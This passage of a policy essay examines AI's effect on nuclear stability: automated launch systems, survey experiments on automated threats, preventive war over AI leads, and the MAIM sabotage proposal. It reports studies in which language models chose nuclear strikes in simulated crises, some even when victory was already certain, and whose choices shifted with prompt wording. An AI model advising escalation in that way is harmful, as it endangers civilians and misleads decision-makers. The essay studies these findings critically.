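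It would also be hard to show that AI had achieved this. Militaries have no recordings of nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so they would have to use simulations. An enemy could try to deceive the software, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that engineers have found it very difficult to make AI systems resist such manipulation.

### Which states would take the risk?

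Horowitz argues that the answer depends mainly on how confident a state is that it could retaliate after being attacked. A confident state can wait, so it has little reason to use AI that is fast but unreliable. But a state that expects to lose its leaders or weapons within minutes may think an unreliable system is better than none. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to use such a system than the United States would.

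The evidence so far only partly fits this. American commanders have wanted to keep a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions, while Russia has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. But Russia has a large and varied arsenal, and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter. The United States has the world's strongest submarine force and still keeps the option of firing its silo-based missiles before an attack lands. China appears to be moving towards launch on warning even as its forces become larger and harder to destroy.

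Horowitz could reply that a state may trust its weapons to survive but fear for its leaders or communications. That may be true of the Soviet Union, but it makes the theory harder to test, because outsiders can count missiles more easily than they can measure confidence. He also explains some of the same cases differently, arguing that autocrats often distrust their officers and may want machines that cannot disobey or join a coup. By that reasoning, even a secure autocracy might automate more than a vulnerable democracy.

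Horowitz expects the danger to change as militaries gain experience with AI. They may trust it too much at first and too little after accidents, but eventually their expectations should match its performance. The early period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Militaries are usually cautious about equipment that might fail, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, so they may never deploy the riskiest systems. They are least cautious when they believe they are about to lose the ability to respond.

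Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, find that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon is putting more effort into using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although it also uses AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. In the recent fighting with Iran, it used AI to help analyse intelligence and plan operations. For now, AI is therefore more likely to affect a nuclear crisis by speeding up a conventional war than by controlling a launch. A government that is losing such a war quickly might loosen its control over its nuclear weapons because it fears it will soon be unable to use them.

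Scharre and Depp also see modest progress towards keeping humans in control. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and an American law passed the following month calls for a human role in such decisions. One recent count lists Russia among seven nuclear-armed states that have made some such promise, but Schwartz and Horowitz say Russia has made none. Even if a state keeps its promise that a human will decide, that person may not have time to think or any information that didn't come from AI.

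### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state might automate its nuclear weapons to deter others from intervening when it attacks. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives the example of Russia invading Estonia and threatening nuclear strikes if NATO intervenes. NATO might not believe that Vladimir Putin would risk his own country's destruction, but it might find the threat more credible if he had programmed a computer to launch the strikes.

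Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on 800 members of the British public in September 2023. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Half of those in the main comparison read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that an AI system would launch automatically, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 people and less dramatic wording, and in October 2024 with 117 members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order.

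| Group | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it reduce support for intervening? |
|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| Public, 2024 | Yes | Not clearly |
| MPs, 2024 | No; about 39 per cent in both versions | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 11 per cent when it was ordinary. More than 40 per cent supported intervention in both cases. A change of this size would matter most to a government that was already undecided. For example, a government willing to accept a 45 per cent risk of nuclear use would back down if automation raised its estimate from 40 to 52 per cent, while one willing to accept only 20 per cent would have backed down anyway.

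The results for MPs are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. The MPs became less willing to intervene but did not think nuclear use was any more likely, although in theory they should become less willing because they think it is more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The difference amounts to about ten people, so a larger group could easily produce a different result.

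The experiments also left out the hardest step for a real aggressor, which is proving that the machine is on and that nobody will turn it off. An aggressor that succeeded would then risk launching an attack because of a false alarm. If the system had a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake each week, the risk of an accidental launch over a ten-week crisis would be almost 10 per cent, and the retaliation would fall on the country that built it. The public respondents saw this danger, rating an accidental launch about 13 points more likely with automation, but the MPs did not.

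### What language models do in simulated crises

Governments are more likely to ask AI for advice than to let it launch weapons, so researchers have studied what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, choose in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

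GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had deadlines. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline, mostly through restraint, and won six of the eight games with one. It reached all-out nuclear war in two of the games with deadlines, but only because a rule that simulated accidents made its chosen action more extreme. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one game, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

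This suggests that time pressure is dangerous, but the games with deadlines had different stories from the others, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The scoring also rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory and a large enough lead won the game. A player trying to win therefore had little reason to make concessions, whatever its attitude to nuclear war.

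*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to testing whether safety from retaliation invites attack. Nine language models advised a country with nuclear weapons whose rival had none and could not retaliate. They chose one final move, from doing nothing to a nuclear launch that would win at once. The study tested each model 30 times in each situation, in English.

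| Model | Launches when losing | Launches when level | Launches when already certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
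| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |

Several models launched every time even though they had already won. But Touchent had told them that their leaders expected victory, called the task an academic game and left out any mention of civilians. Some models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The experiment also had no version in which the rival could retaliate, so it cannot show how much difference immunity made.

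The choices also depended on the language and instructions in the prompt. When Touchent put the same question in Japanese, Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the last situation fell from 40 per cent to zero. The rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to write out all reasoning in English.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less willingness to use nuclear weapons. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation, and collected some 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Models often answered inconsistently when asked the same escalation question five times. All five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent the answers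 included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

GPT-5.2, which took part in all three experiments, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games, almost always launched in Touchent's, and hardly ever chose nuclear use in the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because each of Payne's games involved many decisions. A 2 per cent chance of nuclear use each turn would add up to about 28 per cent over 16 turns, roughly the average length of a game. The rest probably comes from the rules and the wording. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis, but they are stronger evidence that its advice could depend on details its users would not think important.

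These results also do not show that people would do better, because the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. No experiment of this kind shows whether an official would follow a model's advice.

### Could AI slow a crisis down?

Horowitz points out that faster machines can give people more time to decide. In the example of a 30-minute missile flight, leaders had 12 minutes. If AI cut the time for detection and assessment from 10 minutes to 4, they would have 18. With a 15-minute flight, they would have 3 minutes instead of none. The gain is small, but it might give them time to check a second source or call the other government.

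AI could also provide the second source. Suppose a separate AI system checks the crisis alarm that has a 9 per cent chance of being real, and that this system confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms. If it finds no attack, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 0.1 per cent. If it confirms the alarm, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. The check would therefore identify most false alarms but make the few it wrongly confirmed more dangerous. It would help much less if both systems relied on the same satellites, since one faulty signal or one intruder could mislead both.

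Officers would also have to trust the system when its output favoured waiting. Horowitz warns that after early accidents they may distrust AI even once it has become reliable, and so not use it to spot false alarms. He recommends training them in what the software can and cannot do. He also recommends that rivals agree to keep a human in control of launches and to share information about accidents involving autonomous systems. States that doubt they could strike back after an attack might be the least willing to sign such agreements, because they would see the most value in a system that could retaliate automatically.

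Uncrewed weapons could also calm a crisis if they made retaliation more certain. A small nuclear power whose bombers could stay in the air for weeks without a crew might worry less about a surprise attack on its airfields. But it would have to trust a machine to carry nuclear weapons with nobody aboard to notice if something went wrong.

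## Would a state falling behind in AI attack before its rival became safe?

Better sensors, cyber weapons and interceptors would each weaken a rival's ability to retaliate, and a large lead in AI might improve all three at once. A government that saw its rival gaining such a lead might launch a preventive attack while it still hoped to stop that rival. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its oil was running out and the American navy would soon be far larger than its own.

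### Why a promise may not be enough

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that even when one state is rising fast, a bargain exists that both sides prefer to war. But the rising state cannot commit to honouring that bargain once it is stronger.

Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of the territory's remaining value, and the winner would keep the rest. The declining state has an even chance of winning now, so war now is worth 400 to it. Next year its chance will fall to 10 per cent, and a war over the remaining nine years will be worth only 72. Its rival will then have no reason to give it more than 72 in total over those years. Even if the rival hands over the full 100 this year, waiting is worth 172 to the declining state, so it does better to fight now.

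An even split for all ten years would give each side 500, which is better for both than war. But from next year on, the rival would lose 450 by keeping that promise and only 72 by breaking it.

War becomes hard to avoid when the declining state would lose more by waiting a year than its rival can give it in that year. Both the size and the speed of the decline therefore matter. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent, war next year would be worth 324 to it. The rival could make waiting worth up to 424 by giving it all of this year's 100, which is enough to keep the peace. If the chance fell to 10 per cent, but by only five points a year, the declining state would never lose more than 76 by waiting another year, and its rival could make up that loss out of the year's 100.

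### Could a lead in AI bring such a shift?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to the United States. Some writers think that the only country with very powerful AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in everything that mattered indefinitely. Against a nuclear-armed rival, this would require near-immunity from retaliation. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible but worry that other governments might believe in it and fear for their countries' survival.

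A simple formula shows what such a government would have to weigh. Let L be its loss if a rival came to dominate it, q the probability that this will happen if it does nothing, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and K the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Attacking is better than waiting when

q > K / (sL)

If L is 1,000, K is 80 and an attack is sure to work, the government should attack once it thinks domination is more than 8 per cent likely. Patell and Guest point out that the danger is real only if the advantage is possible, the rival is on course to get it, and the rival wants to use it. If the government puts these at 50, 40 and 50 per cent, q is 10 per cent and it attacks. If the rival's promises lower the last figure to 25 per cent, q falls to 5 per cent and the government waits, even though it doesn't fully believe them.

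James Fearon thinks L is much smaller than the alarmed accounts suggest. In his chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. He notes that a disarming strike would be difficult and could not be rehearsed, and that a defender could respond in many ways. It could put missile submarines in a large lake, beyond the reach of enemy navies, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and Fearon expects that to remain true even if its enemies have far better AI. If the weaker state would lose only 100 instead of 1,000 from its rival's lead in AI, the threshold for attacking rises from 8 to 80 per cent.

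Fearon is probably right about a country with well-protected forces, given how hard it is to find every submarine or stop every missile. His argument is weaker for a country whose forces are exposed today, since it depends on that country making changes in time. In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than its actual capabilities. Leaders also have no expert view to rely on. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and reported that none was confident they could predict how AI would affect security.

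The shift may also be slower than a laboratory breakthrough would suggest. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. In a November 2026 paper, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also finds that armed forces take up new technology slowly. If interceptors and sensors take years to build, a worried rival has years to adapt, as in the five-point decline example. Cyber weapons and better analysis of existing sensor data could arrive much faster, so they are more likely to cause the sudden shift that makes bargaining fail.

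### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to producing superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect superintelligence to give a state that alone possessed it weapons that could overturn nuclear deterrence. They want to use the threat of sabotage to build a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state would refrain from a bid for dominance because it knew that its rivals would respond with sabotage.

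The attacks would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyber attacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. To make the system safer, states would tell each other what they would not tolerate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls, because a state sabotages its rival's project to stop it before it does any harm, not to punish an attack. That makes it deterrence by denial, backed by a standing threat of preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and say critics are wrong to judge MAIM by whether it meets the conditions for nuclear retaliation. MAIM assumes that a state can see when a rival is getting too close, that it can stop the rival's project, and that the fighting will not spread.

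### Could a rival see the threshold?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They think this is the most likely way for one country to pull far ahead. They also use this argument to answer Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney, who doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when they are probably only months apart.

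In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies could tell when a rival had reached this point. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much, and satellites can't photograph it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and equipment than comparable American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. A government might also see its rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

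David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support drawing the line earlier if necessary. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyber attack without saying exactly what would provoke one, and no rival has tested them.

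That comparison is only partly convincing, because vague limits work better when a violation is obvious. Everyone would notice if the power went out across the United States. But research could pass from people to machines gradually, with human staff approving fewer decisions each month, and a government could honestly disagree with its rival about whether the limit had been crossed.

Better information might not keep the peace either. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that the danger comes mostly from a long period of uncertainty about each state's capabilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Powell's work suggests that this depends on what the information reveals. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. It went to war as it became more certain that he wanted more than it would ever give. A state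 that learned its rival was two years from superintelligence might be more likely to attack deliberately, even though it would be less likely to attack by mistake.

### Could sabotage stop a project?

The most advanced AI projects are easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres these projects use cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few vulnerable links. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States.

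Damaging a building may not stop a programme, however, because the owner can keep copies of its models and algorithms elsewhere and move the work to other machines. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress. In the formula, halving an attack's chance of success doubles the threshold for attacking, from 8 to 16 per cent. A delay can also reverse the two sides' positions. If a country is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by a year, it falls six months behind and has its own reason to sabotage its rival.

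Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*: a state loses its project whether it gives up or carries on and is sabotaged. Suppose success would be worth 100, the work costs 5, and sabotage would stop the project nine times out of ten. Carrying on is still worth 5 on average, while giving up is worth nothing. The threat of sabotage deters only if it adds a further penalty or makes success very unlikely.

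Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend money on protection, might avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. Slowing a race and learning about a rival are real benefits, but they fall short of the original promise that states would not bid for dominance at all.

### Would sabotage stay limited?

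MAIM works best if AI projects remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. This reverses Schelling's advice to protect the weapons that deterrence depends on. It also conflicts with ordinary security, because defences that keep criminals from stealing a dangerous model will usually hinder a foreign government too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies made their projects resistant to hacking, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

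Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. The householder and the burglar face such a spiral because shooting first keeps a man from being shot. Destroying a rival's data centre gives much less protection, since the rival can still send hackers or missiles against the attacker's, unless the destroyed centre also ran the rival's cyber weapons or helped direct its forces. Arnold's spiral therefore becomes more likely as militaries rely more on the same computers as AI researchers.

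Mueller observes that even a small chance of success can justify an attack when the attacker has almost nothing to lose by trying, which is true of many cyber operations but of few invasions. Attackers may also hope to stay anonymous. Hendrycks and Khoja say their proposal does not require anyone to identify the saboteur, because a state's fear of losing its project is a deterrent whoever the saboteur might be. But the victim could still retaliate against the wrong country.

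Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply is that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They are right that states would spy on and perhaps sabotage one another anyway. But the proposal still has to do better than other policies, some of which would make sabotage less attractive instead of organising it.

A state that is behind may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to use faster. Sabotage would destroy the work it hoped to copy. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

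### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. States have attacked such programmes several times, with mixed results.

| Attack | Effect on the programme | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | Destroyed the Osirak reactor; Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret by enriching uranium | None at the time; Iraq was already at war with Iran |
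| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | Destroyed a nearly finished reactor, which Syria is not known to have replaced | None; Syria denied that it was a reactor, and Israel said nothing officially until 2018 |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Early American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to two years | More than 500 missiles at Israel and 14 at an American base in Qatar |
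| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2026 | Failed to end the programme | Attacks across the Gulf, including on commercial data centres |

Syria is the clearest success. It helped that Israel did not boast about the attack, because the Syrian government could then avoid responding. Iraq is a more doubtful case. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the bombing turned a hesitant programme into a determined and secret one, which survived until the Gulf War of 1991. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities or force Tehran to bargain them away had still not succeeded by November 2026, according to Perry World House.

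A reactor is a single large building that takes years to replace. Uranium enrichment is easier to spread out and hide, and attacks on it have worked less well. AI development needs large facilities, but the knowledge can move, so it resembles enrichment more than a reactor. AI could also advance much faster than either, so a delay of two years might matter more.

The comparison fails most seriously over retaliation, because none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. China and the United States could do far worse to each other. If the likely harm from retaliation raised K from 80 to 400, the threshold for attacking would rise from 8 to 40 per cent, or to 80 per cent if the attack had only a 50 per cent chance of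 working.

These attacks also came from the stronger side. Israel is widely believed to have had the only nuclear weapons in the region each time, and it was trying to keep that advantage. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a monopolist is the likelier attacker. The attacks somewhat support the argument that safety from retaliation invites attack. They provide almost no evidence about whether a nuclear power falling behind would strike a stronger one.

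### Making the weaker side less afraid

A state that is sure it can retaliate has less to fear from a rival's lead. Larger or better hidden arsenals are the most direct answer to the commitment problem because they provide this assurance without requiring anyone to trust a promise. But they take time to build. If a rival's lead would become dangerous in two years and new submarines take eight, the weaker state has to rely on other measures, such as dispersing its launchers or adding decoys, for the six years in between. Some of Fearon's suggestions, such as smuggling bombs into an enemy's cities, would create terrible risks of accident and theft.

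Limits on interceptors would help by keeping retaliation effective even with the few missiles that survive a first strike. The ABM Treaty shows that rivals can agree on such limits, and inspectors can count launch sites and satellites. Sensors are harder to limit. A treaty could restrict the number of radar satellites, but new software could make the permitted ones much more useful without any visible change. NIPP argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and should not be treated as a weapon that inspectors can count. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, also think AI is hard to inspect, because military and civilian AI are often identical and checking one would expose secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

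Governments could instead check how AI chips are used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with an extra processor that would report on the chip's work or block forbidden uses. Rivals would have to trust the design, so they might develop it together or each supply a processor that checks the other's. Inspectors would watch the factories and take some finished chips apart. If they examined one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a state that had tampered with 1,000 chips, and a 95 per cent chance if it had tampered with 3,000. They would almost certainly miss a single altered chip, and one chip might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

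Chips without the extra processor would also need tracking. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them. The other 20,000 would be too few for a dangerous project that needs 200,000. They would be enough if better algorithms cut that number to 15,000, so any limit would need regular revision.

Checking what a state does now is easier than guaranteeing what it will do once it is far ahead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make a promise of restraint believable. A public pledge would do little by itself, because an aggressive government might make the same pledge as a peaceful one. It would do so if, for example, it valued dominance at 1,000 and lost only 50 by breaking its word. Governments also change. If each of the next five elections had a 20 per cent chance of producing an aggressive leader, the chance of at least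 one would be 67 per cent. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make domination difficult or impossible, such as hardware that prevents an AI system from having certain capabilities. They admit that the strongest of these measures depend on technology that does not exist.

Other researchers want to make AI projects harder to disrupt, which is nearly the opposite of MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a more resilient AI industry, so that an attacker would gain little. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with restraint and reassurance. Resilience makes an attack less likely to work, but it does not reduce the rival's fear of domination, and a frightened rival might turn to more violent methods. Resilience is safer if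 the rival's nuclear forces are also secure.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

The November 2024 agreement that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons was a political statement with no way to check compliance. Perry World House finds that governments have readily rejected the idea of an AI system launching nuclear weapons but have made no formal commitments against it.

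When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he urged safeguards on AI and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they still agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to approving a list of targets in a few seconds. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement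 would work.

These understandings could reduce the risk of a launch that no leader intended. They do not limit what would make a state safe from retaliation: the tracking of submarines and launchers, intrusion into command networks, missile defences, or the computing power behind a bid for superintelligence. A human leader who believed that a first strike would succeed could order one without breaking any promise made so far. Meanwhile, New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and it never covered China.

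### Why a leader might accept limits

The leading state has the most to give up in a general slowdown. NIPP argues that China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, and so would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. This is a strong objection to an unverifiable general slowdown.

The argument against limits is weaker when the limits are narrower, because a lead that frightens a nuclear-armed rival is worth less than it appears. Suppose the ability to dominate a rival is worth 50 units to the leading state, but pursuing it raises the chance of a war that would do the state 1,000 units of harm by ten percentage points. The expected harm is 100 units, so the state does better to give up that ability. Pursuing it makes sense only if the added risk of war is below 5 percentage points. Patell and Guest make this case on grounds of American self-interest,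 and note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war.

Rival leaders may also share some fears. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a state that let AI systems design their successors might lose control of them, which would threaten both its allies and enemies. Fearon worries more about AI helping terrorists make biological weapons, and thinks the leading powers might cooperate to prevent it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

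A leading state could most easily accept limits that protect its rival's ability to retaliate without slowing its own AI research. It could cap its missile interceptors, keep its submarine hunters out of certain waters, or stay out of its rival's nuclear command networks. An interceptor cap is the easiest of these to verify, but Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, makes it the least likely.
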